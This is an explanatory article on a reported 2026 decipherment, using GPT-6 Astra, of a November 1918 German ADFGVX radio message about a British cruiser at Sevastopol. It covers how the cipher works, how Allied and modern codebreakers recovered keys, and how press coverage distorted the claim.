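# The German radio message of November 1918 deciphered with GPT-6 Astra

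## What was announced in September 2026

In late November 1918, about two weeks after the armistice ended the fighting in the First World War, a German radio station transmitted a short message in ADFGVX. This was a German hand cipher of that year whose transmitted text uses only those six letters. A copy survived without a known solution. On 17 September 2026, a pseudonymous writer, prinz, published a German text for the message produced by OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra. On this reading, the message reports a British cruiser at Sevastopol, the naval port in Crimea, and an Allied squadron due to follow.

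prinz announced the result in two places on the same day. A short post on the social network X gave the German text and its translation. prinz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra Solves a WWI German Radio Cipher*, a longer post on the newsletter platform Substack, added the keyword, a worked account of how the first symbols come out, and pictures of the ship's log that served as a check. This is a blog post by one person. Nobody else signed it, and prinz does not mention asking a specialist to go over the solution.

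### The text and the claim

The first half of the German text is "EIN ENGLISCHER KREUZER EINLIEG X SEWASTOPOL X S4STEN X", which prinz translates as "AN ENGLISH CRUISER ARRIVED AT SEVASTOPOL ON THE ?4TH". The second half is "EIN GESCHWADER DER X ALLIIERTEN FOLGT 26STEN X", or "AN ALLIED SQUADRON FOLLOWS ON THE 26TH".

The German text contains apparent errors. The Xs have no counterpart in the translation and seem to serve as stops, although one falls between "der" and "Alliierten", where no stop belongs. EINLIEG is not a German word, but it is one letter away from EINLIEF, a form of the verb for a ship coming into port, and the translation follows that sense. S4STEN has a letter where a digit should be, and prinz put a question mark there in the English version. The missing digit seems to be a 2, because the log of the cruiser HMS Canterbury records the ship's arrival at Sevastopol on 24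 November 1918. Codebreakers call a wrong, missing or extra symbol a garble. It can come from a mistake in enciphering, sending or interception.

prinz made two claims about this text and hedged both. One is that it is what the sender wrote. Here the post has GPT-6 Astra solving the cipher, but offers the German as what the model "believes" the original to have been. The other is that nobody had read the message before. prinz limited that claim with "to my knowledge" in both posts, and closed the longer one by calling the work a "minor (but I think really cool) result" and an illustration of what the model can do.

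Anyone can examine the key and the ship's log, which bear on whether the deciphered text is right. Whether the reading is the first depends on what other people have done, perhaps without publishing it, and prinz reports only not knowing of an earlier one. Antipov (2026), in *Секрет Севастополя раскрыт спустя целый век*, a report on the Russian security site SecurityLab, addressed the two claims separately, noting that prinz had cited no independent check of the solution and that the claim of a first reading rested on what prinz knew of.

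### Reading a message and recovering a key

Much of the confusion that followed comes from words such as "cracked" and "solved", which cover quite different pieces of work.

The plaintext is the message before encryption, here the German text about the cruiser and the squadron. The ciphertext is the message as transmitted, here 170 letters, each of them A, D, F, G, V or X. The key is the secret setting that sender and receiver share. In ADFGVX it has two parts: a table that turns each letter or digit of the plaintext into a pair of the six letters, and a column order used to shuffle the resulting string. Because the key is hard to remember, both sides can build it from a keyword. The keyword prinz gives is TRUPPENVERSCHIEBUNG, "troop movement".

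Reading a message with a known key means undoing the sender's steps in reverse order, which is laborious by hand but trivial for a computer. With the wrong key, the same steps produce nonsense. Key recovery is the harder task of working out an unknown key from the ciphertext, usually with the help of other messages in the same key or a guess at some of the words. A codebreaker who recovers a key can then read every other message that used it.

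By prinz's own account, deciphering the Sevastopol message was much closer to reading with a known key. The Germans' ADFGVX system was well understood in 2026, a list of known keys was available online, and codebreakers had already read hundreds of messages in the same cipher. The keyword, TRUPPENVERSCHIEBUNG, appears in a history of German military ciphers by J. Rives Childs. The difficulty was that, according to prinz, the keyword came into use on 9 December 1918, twelve days after the message was sent on 27 November, so a person going by the dates would have had no reason to try it.

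Семеренко (2026) wrote in *Столетняя загадка*, an article on the Ukrainian news site Focus, that the model had matched the right key to a particular message rather than broken an unknown cipher from scratch. This was more exact than most of the English headlines. prinz's title uses "cipher", as hobbyists often do, for a single encrypted message, but a reader who takes the word to mean a system of encryption will conclude that GPT-6 Astra defeated ADFGVX.

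OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose AI model, on 3 September 2026, according to Tech Times UK's *GPT-6 Astra Cracks a 108-Year-Old WW1 Cipher* (2026). OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes it as a model for computer use, web browsing, software engineering, cybersecurity, science and professional work. OpenAI gave it first to a limited number of organisations and then, over the following days, to paying ChatGPT users.

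### How the claim changed in the press

News coverage first dropped the qualification "to my knowledge" from the claim that no one had read the message before. The phrase is missing from the headline of Tyson (2026), *ChatGPT-6 Astra cracks 108-year-old unsolved WWI German code for the first time*, published on the technology site Tom's Hardware on 19 September. That headline merges the names of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chat application, and GPT-6 Astra, a model that people can also use without the application. InternetUA's *ChatGPT розшифрував німецький військовий шифр, який не могли зламати 106 років* (2026), published in Ukrainian a day later, left out the model's name and credited ChatGPT.

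Other outlets were more careful. Williams (2026), writing on the hardware site Hackaday, used "appears" in the headline *World War I Coded Message Appears Cracked, Finally*. The Hungarian site PCWPlus, in *Első világháborús német rádióüzenetet fejtett meg az ChatGPT*, kept the caveat about the limit of prinz's knowledge and said that experts had not confirmed the solution, though it thought the match with the naval records made a correct reading fairly likely.

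prinz dates the transmission to 27 November 1918, as do Antipov and Семеренко, who both link to prinz's post. Tech Times UK and InternetUA give 29 November. *106 лет никто не мог прочитать немецкий шифр времени Первой мировой войны* (Dexter, 2026), on the Russian technology site iXBT, had already given the later date on the evening of 19 September. It appeared less than three hours after Tyson's article and lists Tom's Hardware and the German portal Scienceblogs.de as its sources, but not prinz's post, so the error may have come from Tom's Hardware. Alternatively, an earlier version of prinz's Substack post may have had a different date, since prinz last edited it early on 19 September, some ten hours before Tyson's article came out.

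Dexter and InternetUA also say the message went undeciphered for 106 years. That figure is wrong, since November 1918 was almost 108 years before September 2026.

**The addressee.** Dexter describes the message as meant for the German military command. Tech Times UK says it went to the German High Command and was apparently intended for a naval command officer or an admiral. Neither outlet gives a source, and no addressee appears in the plaintext or in the text of prinz's post. The detail may come from a heading above the ciphertext, since the post reproduces the message as a picture, with a reference to page 217. No published transcription of such a heading has been found, so the addressee remains unconfirmed.

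*GPT-6 Astra descifra un mensaje cifrado de la Primera Guerra Mundial* (2026), published by the Spanish news site Qué! on 30 September, credits OpenAI instead of prinz. Its summary says OpenAI "habría descifrado" ("is said to have deciphered") the message, a conditional that Spanish journalists use for unconfirmed reports. OpenAI built the model, but prinz's account gives the company no part in choosing the message or running the attempt. Семеренко, otherwise one of the more exact reporters, at one point treats Astra as the name of the company behind GPT-6. Several outlets call prinz a developer, a description that does not come from the Substack post.

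Sources also disagree about how the model got the keyword, a less visible disagreement that matters more for judging the model. Родина's *Немецкую шифровку 1918-го про Севастополь взломал ИИ и нашел странную нестыковку* (2026), a Russian history magazine article that relies on the website Daily Galaxy, says the model received the keyword from outside. InternetUA says the AI found the key itself, and Tech Times UK describes it as "testing" the word. prinz wrote only that the model "used" TRUPPENVERSCHIEBUNG as the encryption word, as Childs describes it, which is compatible with all three accounts. A model that searched the literature, found a list of keys and tried one outside its recorded dates did considerably more than a model that received the word in its instructions. prinz did not publish the prompt or the session in the post.

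Tyson's headline calls the message a "fleet warning", and Tech Times UK calls it a radio alert. prinz uses neither term. If the log of HMS Canterbury is right, both arrivals had already happened by 27 November, and Родина finds it puzzling that German signallers would send a warning about a past event. The puzzle arises partly because headlines called the message a warning. Семеренко points out that it was sent after the armistice and could not have been a warning that changed the course of the war; she takes it as a statement of what was going on. Even if it was a report, the present tense of FOLGT ("follows") is odd in a message sent on the 27th about the 26th.

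Rodina also places a question mark before the 4 in the deciphered text and attributes it to a German radio operator's mistake. The German text has an S there, and prinz added the question mark in the English translation.

### The Enigma message of the same week

A second old German message, also involving GPT-6 Astra, made news at the same time and is easy to confuse with the 1918 one. On 15 September 2026 Carter Leffer asked Frode Weierud of Crypto Cellar Research, a website on the history of cryptography, to validate a solution to a German Army message of 10 July 1941. Weierud confirmed the key and the plaintext in *The MVUEH Break* (2026). The message is called MVUEH, after a five-letter group, and attempts to break it had failed since 2005.

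IT之家's *开发者借助OpenAI GPT-6 Astra，破译83年前德军无线电密文* (2026), a Chinese report on the Enigma message, came out on 17 September, the day of prinz's announcement. The security writer Bruce Schneier covered the story five days later in *GPT-6 Astra Breaks an Old Enigma Message* (2026), calling it "pretty amazing". Tyson covered both messages for Tom's Hardware under similar headlines. *ChatGPT-6 Astra cracks 85-year-old 1941 Enigma-coded message in two days* (Tyson, 2026) came out a week after his article on the Sevastopol message.

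The 1941 message was encrypted with the Enigma, an electromechanical cipher machine, and in it a soldier asks for directions for a march. GPT-6 Astra had to recover the key, which was unknown and different from the other keys on record for that day, whereas the keyword for the 1918 message was already in print.

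## How the ADFGVX cipher works

A German clerk enciphered an ADFGVX message with pencil and paper. The clerk first used the table to replace the plaintext with symbols, then shuffled the symbols by columnar transposition. In a small worked example on ScienceBlogs, the cryptography blogger Klaus Schmeh enciphers I HAVE A DREAM using the keywords HOUSE for the substitution and ROBIN for the transposition.

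### The substitution table

The table has six rows and six columns, both labelled with the letters A, D, F, G, V and X. Its 36 cells hold the 26 letters of the alphabet and the ten digits. Schmeh fills the table with the keyword HOUSE, then the remaining letters in alphabetical order, then the digits. Any repeated letters in a keyword would be left out, because each character can appear in only one cell.

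| | A | D | F | G | V | X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | H (AA) | O (AD) | U (AF) | S (AG) | E (AV) | A (AX) |
| **D** | B (DA) | C (DD) | D (DF) | F (DG) | G (DV) | I (DX) |
| **F** | J (FA) | K (FD) | L (FF) | M (FG) | N (FV) | P (FX) |
| **G** | Q (GA) | R (GD) | T (GF) | V (GG) | W (GV) | X (GX) |
| **V** | Y (VA) | Z (VD) | 0 (VF) | 1 (VG) | 2 (VV) | 3 (VX) |
| **X** | 4 (XA) | 5 (XD) | 6 (XF) | 7 (XG) | 8 (XV) | 9 (XX) |

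Each letter of the plaintext becomes the label of its row followed by the label of its column, which is the pair in brackets. The letter I stands in row D and column X, so it becomes DX. H, in the top left corner, becomes AA. The whole message comes out like this:

| I | H | A | V | E | A | D | R | E | A | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DX | AA | AX | GG | AV | AX | DF | GD | AV | AX | FG |

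Eleven letters have become 22 symbols, and the spaces between words have disappeared. German clerks often wrote an X in place of a space or full stop. An X follows every word in a November 1918 message to the German legation in Constantinople, which Lasry (2018) works through in *A Methodology for the Cryptanalysis of Classical Ciphers with Search Metaheuristics*. The X between DER and ALLIIERTEN in the Sevastopol text may therefore be an ordinary word break.

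The six letters were chosen because their Morse signals differ enough to reduce mistakes when radio reception is noisy, according to the historian David Kahn, whom Konheim cites in *Cryptanalysis of ADFGVX Encipherment Systems*.

### The transposition

The clerk now writes the 22 symbols in rows of five under the letters of ROBIN:

| R | O | B | I | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | X | A | A | A |
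| X | G | G | A | V |
| A | X | D | F | G |
| D | A | V | A | X |
| F | G | | | |

Since 22 is not a multiple of five, the last row has only two symbols. The columns under R and O therefore have five symbols each, and the other three have four.

The keyword fixes the order in which the clerk reads out the columns. In alphabetical order its letters are B, I, N, O, R, so the column under B comes first:

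| Column | Symbols, from top to bottom |
|---|---|
| B | AGDV |
| I | AAFA |
| N | AVGX |
| O | XGXAG |
| R | DXADF |

Written one after another, the columns give the ciphertext AGDV AAFA AVGX XGXAG DXADF. Schmeh leaves spaces to show where the columns end. The Germans transmitted the symbols in groups of five, here AGDVA AFAAV GXXGX AGDXA DF, so an eavesdropper could not tell from the spacing where the columns ended.

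Codebreakers usually write a column order as numbers. ROBIN becomes 5-4-1-2-3, because R comes last of its five letters in the alphabet, O fourth, and so on. Repeated letters are by convention numbered from left to right, so MYKEY, the sample keyword on CrypTool's educational web page *ADFG(V)X*, becomes 3-4-2-1-5. Keys in actual use were much longer, and those that Lasry studied have between 16 and 23 columns. The message to the legation, for example, has 78 symbols and a 20-column key, so it fills three full rows and a last row of 18.

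To decipher a message, the receiver works backwards. In Schmeh's example, the ciphertext has 22 symbols and the keyword ROBIN has five letters, so there are four full rows with two symbols left over. These two belong under the first two letters of the keyword, so the columns under R and O are one symbol longer than the others. The receiver cuts the ciphertext into columns of these lengths, puts them back under ROBIN, reads along the rows, and looks up each pair of symbols in the table.

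### Why the combination is stronger than either stage

Substitution on its own is weak because a letter always gets the same pair. The three As in I HAVE A DREAM all become AX. In a long German text, the most common pair would very probably stand for E, and a codebreaker could work out other letters by counting pairs in the same way. CrypTool rates the substitution alone no higher than the Caesar cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. That is a little harsh, since a Caesar cipher has only 25 possible shifts while a mixed table takes some work to reconstruct, but a codebreaker can break either one fairly quickly with frequency counts.

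Transposition alone is weak for a different reason, because it moves the letters without changing them. James Rives Childs, an American lieutenant who worked on these ciphers in France, explains in *German Military Ciphers from February to November 1918* that this offered little security in German because an H nearly always follows a C. In one message of May 1918, three Cs stood at the same intervals as an H, a K and another H further on. Setting those two stretches side by side produced the familiar German combinations CH and CK, and the distance between the stretches helped to show that the 205 letters formed five columns of 41.

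In ADFGVX, each stage makes up for a weakness of the other. The substitution leaves no Cs and Hs for a codebreaker to match, and the transposition separates the pairs that a codebreaker would want to count. In Schmeh's example, the two halves of the first A end up at positions 9 and 19 of the ciphertext, those of the second A at 20 and 15, and those of the third at 8 and 12. None of the eleven pairs stays together. Someone who had the right table but did not undo the transposition would read the ciphertext as SGHJEX74R4D.

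Cryptographers call this splitting of letters fractionation. It hides the letter frequencies but doesn't remove them. Some symbols label rows full of common letters and others label rows full of rare ones, so a symbol can appear much more often as the left half of a pair than as the right half. In a sample table that Lasry reproduces, A is the left half of 284 pairs in every thousand and the right half of 169. Years after the war, American codebreakers used this imbalance to develop a general method for breaking the cipher.

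The number of possible keys is a misleading measure of the cipher's strength. Lasry puts it at about 10^64, counting every way to fill the table and every ordering of 16 to 23 columns. In *The Contribution of the Cryptographic Bureaus in the World War*, the Swedish cipher expert Gylden (1935) warned against judging a cipher by such figures. He argued that a system's security depends first on how people use it, and the wartime history of ADFGVX supports his view.

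### What a garble does

A wrong symbol garbles only one letter, because every other symbol stays in its proper place. If the receiver of Schmeh's message hears the first A of the ciphertext as a D, the pair AA, which stands for H, becomes DA, which stands for B, and the text reads I BAVE A DREAM.

A missing symbol is far more damaging. If the first A is lost, 21 symbols remain, and the receiver expects four full rows and one symbol over. Only the column under R now seems long. The receiver takes the first four symbols, GDVA, as the column under B, but the last of these belongs to the column under I. That column in turn takes a symbol from the next, and so on. The rows come out as DGGAV, XXDFG, AAVAX, DGAAX and F, and the table turns them into FQ35MHY5QA with a symbol left over. Only the A is right, by coincidence. The column under R is intact, but its symbols are paired with the wrong partners.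 An extra symbol shifts the column boundaries in the other direction, with similar results.

The receiver would at least know that something was wrong, because every letter takes two symbols and a correctly enciphered message cannot have an odd number of them. The Germans also sent the number of symbols unencrypted ahead of each ciphertext, but neither check shows where the gap is.

Childs records that on 1 November 1918 Berlin sent Constantinople part of a message about ships bound for Odessa and Nikolayev, in 264 symbols. A second version, with 266 symbols, arrived on 2 November. The clerk had left the A out of NIKOLAJEW the first time. Apart from a few transmission errors, the two plaintexts differed only in this letter. But the key had 19 columns, which 266 symbols fill exactly and 264 do not, so the passages that the two ciphertexts share stood in different places.

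Missing symbols do much less damage when their positions are known. On 3 November 1918 Allied operators intercepted a message in 13 parts. The last part, of 222 symbols, was missing its final 67 and 11 others. Lieutenant H. C. Skinner describes in a note to Childs's report how the Americans read it anyway. They already had the key, and they could work out from the stated length where each column began. Where one half of a pair was missing, the other half narrowed the character down to the six in a single row or column of the table, and the Americans could usually tell from the context which one it was. Only two characters, both digits, remained uncertain.

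Errors like these were common. Lasry found visible transcription errors in about a third of the intercepts that Childs preserved, and wrong letters in nearly all of them once deciphered. A few garbles, such as EINLIEG and S4STEN in the Sevastopol message, are therefore normal for this traffic. Because the rest of that message is readable, they seem to come from wrong symbols, which spoil single letters, rather than from an uncorrected gap.

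### Nebel's design and Painvin's first keys

Fritz Nebel, the German lieutenant who designed the cipher, had specialised in Greek and Latin at school and had no training in cryptography when he joined a telegraph battalion. According to Lasry, the army asked him in early 1918 for a secure new field cipher in time for its spring offensive. The original version, ADFGX, used five letters and a table of 25 cells, with no room for digits or the letter J. Childs, writing in about December 1918, dates its first use to 1 March, while Konheim and CrypTool give 5 March.

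On 1 June the Germans added V as a sixth letter, which made room for J and the ten digits, so clerks no longer had to spell out numbers. Lasry notes that this shortened messages and removed some of the repetition that codebreakers relied on.

Georges Painvin, a captain in the French cipher bureau, recovered the first key on 6 April 1918, for messages sent on the 1st. His material came from the German offensive, whose rapid advance after 21 March let the French intercept a large number of ADFGX messages, according to lecture notes from Northern Kentucky University. By Childs's count, traffic grew from 25 messages a day at the start to as many as 148 in the last days of May. The Allies recovered the keys for only ten days on the Western Front, but those were the busiest days, and the keys opened about half of all the messages intercepted there.

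The best-known success came within days of the change to six letters. A German message of 1 June, which the French read on 3 June, asked for ammunition to be rushed forward, even by day if the enemy was not watching. The French concluded from its contents and the stations involved that an attack was coming near Montdidier. The Germans attacked on the night of 9 June, and the French counterattacked on the 11th. Gylden says this turned the tide of the war, which seems too much to credit to one message. Gylden also thought the message was in code, a system that replaces whole words and phrases using a codebook. William Friedman, the American codebreaker who edited the English translation, corrected this in a footnote, noting that the official French copy was marked as ADFGVX.

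In the late 1960s Nebel met Painvin at a gathering of former cryptologists in Paris. Lasry reports that Nebel was shocked to hear how Painvin had broken the cipher.

### How the Allies recovered keys

During the war, recovering a key depended on luck and on German habits. The US War Department's *General Solution for the ADFGVX Cipher System*, a technical paper of 1934, lists three special cases that codebreakers could solve by the end of the war. They needed messages that shared a key: two with similar beginnings, two with similar endings, or several that exactly filled their rows.

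Messages with similar endings were the most convenient for codebreakers. If two plaintexts end alike, the same symbols fill the bottom rows of both grids. Each column of one message then ends with the same few symbols as some column of the other, and these fragments stay intact when the clerk reads the columns out. By comparing the positions of these fragments, a codebreaker could work out the lengths of the columns and then their order, which left only the substitution to solve. Similar beginnings helped in the same way, by producing matching fragments at the tops of the columns.

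Such pairs turned up because the Germans sent the same text to more than one recipient. On 1 June 1918, one station told two infantry divisions in separate messages that the commander-in-chief was not coming to Selens. The plaintexts differed only in the division number, 14 or 211. The correction of NIKOLAJEW produced another such pair, and with both versions Childs's office recovered the key on 2 November in an hour and a half.

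If the last row of the grid is complete, all the columns have the same length, and a codebreaker who guesses the number of columns knows where each one starts. Childs observed that Berlin always avoided this by adding Xs to any message that would have exactly filled its rows. The stations on the Black Sea generally padded messages until the last row was full.

This approach needed a lot of text. Childs listed three successes, with 87, 69 and 61 complete rows, and thought there was little hope with fewer than 40. At the key lengths Lasry found, the 170 symbols of the Sevastopol message would fill between eight and eleven rows. The methods based on similar beginnings or endings would not work either, because they need more than one message.

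No Allied service found a general method of solving the cipher during the war. Lasry credits Childs with finding one shortly afterwards, but the War Department's paper attributes the solution it presents to other Americans, Frank Rowlett, Solomon Kullback and Abraham Sinkov. Their demonstration used twelve messages enciphered with the same key. Even the computer search that Lasry developed a century after the war needed at least two such messages.

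### Key periods and indicators

The Germans marked each ADFGVX message with an unencrypted word. Messages on the Western Front, where the key changed every day, began with CHI. RICHI marked messages between Berlin and the east. This traffic started in July 1918 and included Constantinople and the Black Sea ports, such as Sevastopol. The number of symbols followed the word, so the two versions of the message about the ships were labeled RICHI 264 and RICHI 266.

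Lasry, Niebel and colleagues (2017) report in *Deciphering ADFGVX messages from the Eastern Front of World War I* that the British and Americans intercepted this eastern traffic from July to December 1918. Its keys lasted longer than those in the west, two days at first and three from 1 September, so each key the codebreakers recovered covered more days of messages. Childs's office recovered the key on 2 November using only messages from the 1st, and telegraphed it to Paris and London as the key for the 1st, 2nd and 3rd. The messages of the following days confirmed this. By the end of November the Allies had recovered 17 eastern keys, covering 44 days.

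The indicator identified a set of keys but did not reliably show where a message came from. Shortly before the armistice, stations behind the German lines in the west also began sending RICHI messages, in the same key as Berlin and the Black Sea. CHI messages continued, with their daily keys.

The three-day rule had exceptions. One key ran for four days, from 28 to 31 October, apparently so that a new one could start on 1 November. Lasry's list also has two keys that overlap on 28 November, one for 25 to 28 November and the other for 28 November to 1 December.

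In a note of 20 November, Childs mentions a deciphered message in which Berlin ordered the Black Sea stations to reuse the keys of 10 to 30 November from 1 to 21 December. If the stations had followed the order exactly, the key of 10 November would have returned on 1 December, but Lasry's list has the key of late November still in use that day. Childs wrote the note before December began, so it is evidence only of what Berlin had ordered.

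## Why the message counted as unsolved

People call an old encrypted message unsolved for at least three reasons. They may mean that no outsider has ever read it, including the codebreakers who first had it, or that nobody has published a reading. Someone who has just solved it may also call it unsolved because they don't know of an earlier solution. The phrase "for the first time" in Tyson's headline implies that no outsider had ever read the Sevastopol message, whereas prinz claimed only not to know of an earlier reading.

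The evidence has a nine-year gap, but it supports the claim that nobody had published a reading of the message before September 2026. Someone may have read it earlier without publishing the result, and at least one Allied codebreaker knew the keyword by 1919.

### How the intercepts survived

Very little of the radio traffic the Allies intercepted in the First World War still exists. Five American stations alone took down 72,688 German messages between the autumn of 1917 and the end of the war, according to the historian David Kahn, whom Lasry quotes. The British Army destroyed nearly all its intelligence files, and only 25 of the 3,330 files on the work of British codebreakers in France remain. Few German army records survived the Second World War and its aftermath.

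The eastern messages are an exception because Childs kept copies of the interception logs. The sheets carry the heading of the American headquarters in France and a note that British stations had intercepted the messages. A typical entry lists the call signs of the sending and receiving stations, the time of interception, any unencrypted address, and the ciphertext in groups of five. Childs passed the logs to a publisher around 1980. Aegean Park Press printed them in 2000, after his death, as an appendix to a new edition of the War Department's *General Solution*.

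The collection runs from 19 September to 7 December 1918 and contains about 460 messages. German rules limited a single transmission to 250 symbols, so clerks split longer messages into parts and encrypted each part separately. This makes 668 ciphertexts, averaging 215 symbols each. The Sevastopol message has 170 symbols, a little shorter than most.

The "108-year-old unsolved" of the headlines refers to the age of the message, not to how long people had been trying to read it. The logs had been in print for only 26 years, and in Schmeh's view hardly anyone took an interest in the unread messages before Lasry came across them.

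prinz cites page 217 for the ciphertext and pages 214–215 for the keyword, but these pages are almost certainly from two different works. Page 217 fits the printed logs, where a message of 22 November is on page 215. The keyword comes from *The History and Principles of German Military Ciphers, 1914–1918*, a manuscript that Childs wrote in Paris in 1919 and never published. A codebreaker who had only the printed logs would therefore not have seen the keyword. According to Lasry, copies of the manuscript are in collections in Virginia and at the National Cryptologic Museum in Fort Meade, and the library of the German armed forces has a German translation from 1969. The manuscript is distinct from the shorter report that Childs wrote in about December 1918 on the ciphers of that year.

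### The computer search

Lasry and colleagues set out to read the whole collection and use it as a historical source. Three of the four worked on codebreaking, while Ingo Niebel, a historian, studied the messages for information about events such as the German withdrawal from Romania and the naval mutiny at Kiel. British and American codebreakers had already read most of this traffic by hand in 1918.

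The team scanned the printed logs and converted them into text with software that recognised only the six letters and the hyphen, which Allied operators had used for a symbol they could not make out. A third of the ciphertexts had visible errors, and the team set these aside. It then sorted the rest by date and ran a program on each day's messages to recover the key.

The program first looks for the column order, ignoring the substitution table. It starts with the best of 10,000 random column orders and improves it by hill climbing. It makes a small change, such as swapping two columns or moving a block of neighbouring ones, keeps the change if the score goes up, and stops when no change helps.

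The score is the index of coincidence, the chance that two pairs of symbols drawn at random from the text are identical. If all 36 pairs were equally common, that chance would be one in 36. In German it is considerably higher because a few letters, especially E, make up much of any text. A wrong column order joins halves of different letters, which evens out the counts. As the order improves, it restores more of the original pairs and the score rises. Once the columns are right, only a simple substitution is left, and a second search of the same kind solves it.

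Keys with an even number of columns caused trouble at first. The program could pair the columns correctly but put the pairs in the wrong order without lowering the score. The team corrected this by also scoring groups of four symbols, which represent two successive plaintext letters.

Lasry measured how much text the program needed by giving it fewer and fewer messages in each key until it failed. For six of the 14 keys, two messages were enough, with between 388 and 566 symbols in total. The hardest key took five messages and 1,000 symbols. A single message of 170 symbols, in a key that no other message in the collection used, would have been far too short for the program to solve.

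After these runs, the team put the recovered keys into a database and tried every key on every message, whatever its date. This deciphered about 400 ciphertexts without transcription errors, many of which were in the wrong day's log. The team then repaired damaged messages, mostly by hand. They restored unclear symbols from context, and where symbols were missing or extra, they tried one position after another.

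They ended up with 618 of the 668 ciphertexts and 14 keys. Eight of the 14 column orders matched ones Childs recorded in the same book. Two more keys corrected mistakes in his list. The last four, for 19 November to 1 December, do not appear in the book.

Of the 50 ciphertexts left over, 36 had too many gaps, mostly because of interference. The other 14 had the correct length, but none of the keys produced a readable text. Lasry suspected that German clerks had made mistakes encrypting most of these. The Sevastopol message was probably one of the 14, since prinz describes a solution that uses all 170 symbols and adds none.

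### Number 46 on Schmeh's list

In February 2017 Schmeh put the leftover messages on his blog as number 46 in a series on the top 50 unsolved encrypted messages. The best-known entry in the series is the Voynich manuscript, an illustrated book in an unknown script that people have puzzled over for generations. The radio message was on the same list even though few codebreakers had ever looked at it.

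Schmeh wrote that about 20 messages remained unsolved, though the team had been unable to read 50. He did not explain the difference, but he may have left out the messages with the largest gaps.

Lasry joined the discussion under the post on the day it appeared. He thought that most of the unsolved messages probably used keys he had already recovered, but contained errors from encryption, transmission or interception. He had read similar messages after a lot of trial and error but had not managed to read these. The next day he posted a table of the 14 keys, with the dates of each and the number of ciphertexts deciphered with it, 618 in all.

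His advice was good. On 1 March a reader called Armin solved the first message by adding two missing symbols. Another reader, Norbert, wrote a simple program that added or removed up to five symbols at two places in a ciphertext, tried every combination, and picked out the result that looked most like German. By 12 March the readers had solved eight messages, though a few words in some of them were still in doubt.

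| Page in the logs | Period of the key | What was wrong with the ciphertext | Subject of the message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | not stated | two symbols missing | two enemy divisions marching on Belgrade |
| 105 | 1–3 November | three symbols too many | a naval telegram for Constantinople |
| 109 | 1–3 November | ten symbols too many | an evening report, again on a march to Belgrade |
| 132 | 4–6 November | one symbol too many | a request to repeat a telegram |
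| 146 | 4–6 November | one group of five missing, another superfluous | the radio station at Kerch in Crimea |
| 171 | 7–9 November | wrong, missing and extra symbols | the rising rouble in Ukraine and Poland |
| 176 | 10–12 November | ten symbols missing | a breakthrough to the north or north-east |
| 215 | 22–24 November | ten symbols missing | an Allied fleet at Kerch |

The message on page 132 shows that a small slip could be enough to leave a message unsolved. The German clerk had written VVV for the letter G, where the table called for VV, so the ciphertext had an odd number of symbols, 155. Because the extra V went in before the transposition, the columns still came out correctly, but every symbol after the slip was paired with the wrong one. With the right key, the text was readable as far as WIEDERHOLE TELEG ("repeat teleg-") and then turned into nonsense. The error was made before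 transmission, so the receiving station would have had the same trouble as the Allies.

Norbert also deciphered a ninth text, a request for 4,000 pairs of boots, but it did not belong on the list because Lasry's team had already deciphered it. Lasry, who knew the collection best, had mistaken it for an unsolved message and sent Schmeh the wrong page because two messages began with the same five symbols.

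In mid-March Norbert partly restored two damaged sections of a message on page 164. The next success was a message of 13 November on page 187, which has two parts, the first marked CHI and the second RICHI. Norbert thought it unlikely that the sender had changed keys halfway through, and on 30 April he suggested that both parts were in the CHI key. Lasry ran his program on the two parts together and on 3 May reported a 16-column key that was not in his table. The message was an order to monitor all Russian and Polish army radio traffic. The Germans had sent the same order a few hours earlier in a different key, and Lasry's team had already read that version.

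It is unclear how many messages were still unsolved in 2026. prinz said "over a dozen", but if the list began with 20, and the readers solved eight, partly restored two and then read two more, about eight should have remained. prinz may have subtracted only the first eight, or the list may have been longer than Schmeh's round figure. Accounts also differed at the time. Schmeh thought on 3 March that most or perhaps all of the messages were solved, while Norbert wrote nine days later that the readers were not yet halfway.

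prinz presents the Sevastopol message as part of this set, and the page reference has the same form as those the readers used. The 56 comments under Schmeh's post refer to about a dozen pages of the logs, but page 217 is not among them. That would be natural for a message with which nobody had made any progress, though it leaves prinz's post as the evidence that the message was on the list.

### A key missing from the table

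Repairing garbles by adding and removing symbols under the listed keys worked well in March 2017, but it could not have solved this message, because its key was not among the 14 listed. The message's key, TRUPPENVERSCHIEBUNG, has 19 letters and gives a column order beginning 16-13-17. The key the table gives for 27 November, which covers 25–28 November, has 23 columns. Only the keys for 1–3 and 16–18 November have 19 columns, and their orders begin 3-16-4 and 7-12-1.

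prinz also links to a separate file of known keys on Schmeh's site. Schmeh announced that the keys were available there in direct reply to Lasry's table, so the file most likely has the same 14. It is telling that prinz credits the keyword to Childs's manuscript and not to this file.

Lasry's team did not solve the message because they lacked its key, TRUPPENVERSCHIEBUNG. They tried all their keys on all the messages, so if this one had been in their database, they would probably have solved the message along with the hundreds of others. GPT-6 Astra's explanation for why nobody had solved it, as prinz reports it, is that the message's date did not match the keyword's. That mismatch would not have misled Lasry's team, since they did not choose keys by date.

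The dates of the collection probably explain why they lacked it. The last message in the logs is from 7 December, two days before the keyword is supposed to have come into regular use, and Lasry's program needed several hundred symbols of text to recover a key. His table does list one key for the following days, repeating the key of 16 to 18 November for 7 to 9 December. The repeat comes exactly 21 days later, as Berlin's order to reuse the November keys would require.

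The remaining way to find the keyword was the manuscript. Lasry knew of the manuscript and describes it in his thesis, but he recovered his list of keys from the messages themselves and compared it with the keys printed alongside the logs. A person could have found the word in the manuscript and tried it on a November message in very little time, but no one is known to have done so before GPT-6 Astra.

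### Whether anyone had read it before

The message cannot have been among the 618 that Lasry's team read, because they read all of those with keys from the table. Nor did anyone solve it in the discussion on Schmeh's blog. The last comment there, in which Norbert says he is preparing a table of the readers' solutions, dates from 17 September 2017, exactly nine years before prinz's announcement. Someone could have published a solution elsewhere in those years, and prinz does not describe looking for one. So prinz's statement about knowing of no earlier reading adds only a little to the 2017 record.

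The keys printed with the logs include none for the days after 18 November 1918. This suggests that Childs's office may have read little of the traffic from those days, or at least that Childs kept no record of it doing so. By then the armistice was in force and the messages were much less urgent.

However, Childs's 1919 manuscript contains the keyword, and whoever gave it to him could have tried it on the unread messages. British codebreakers were also working on the traffic. If one of them read the message about the cruiser, the worksheet may have been lost, like the other 3,305 files.

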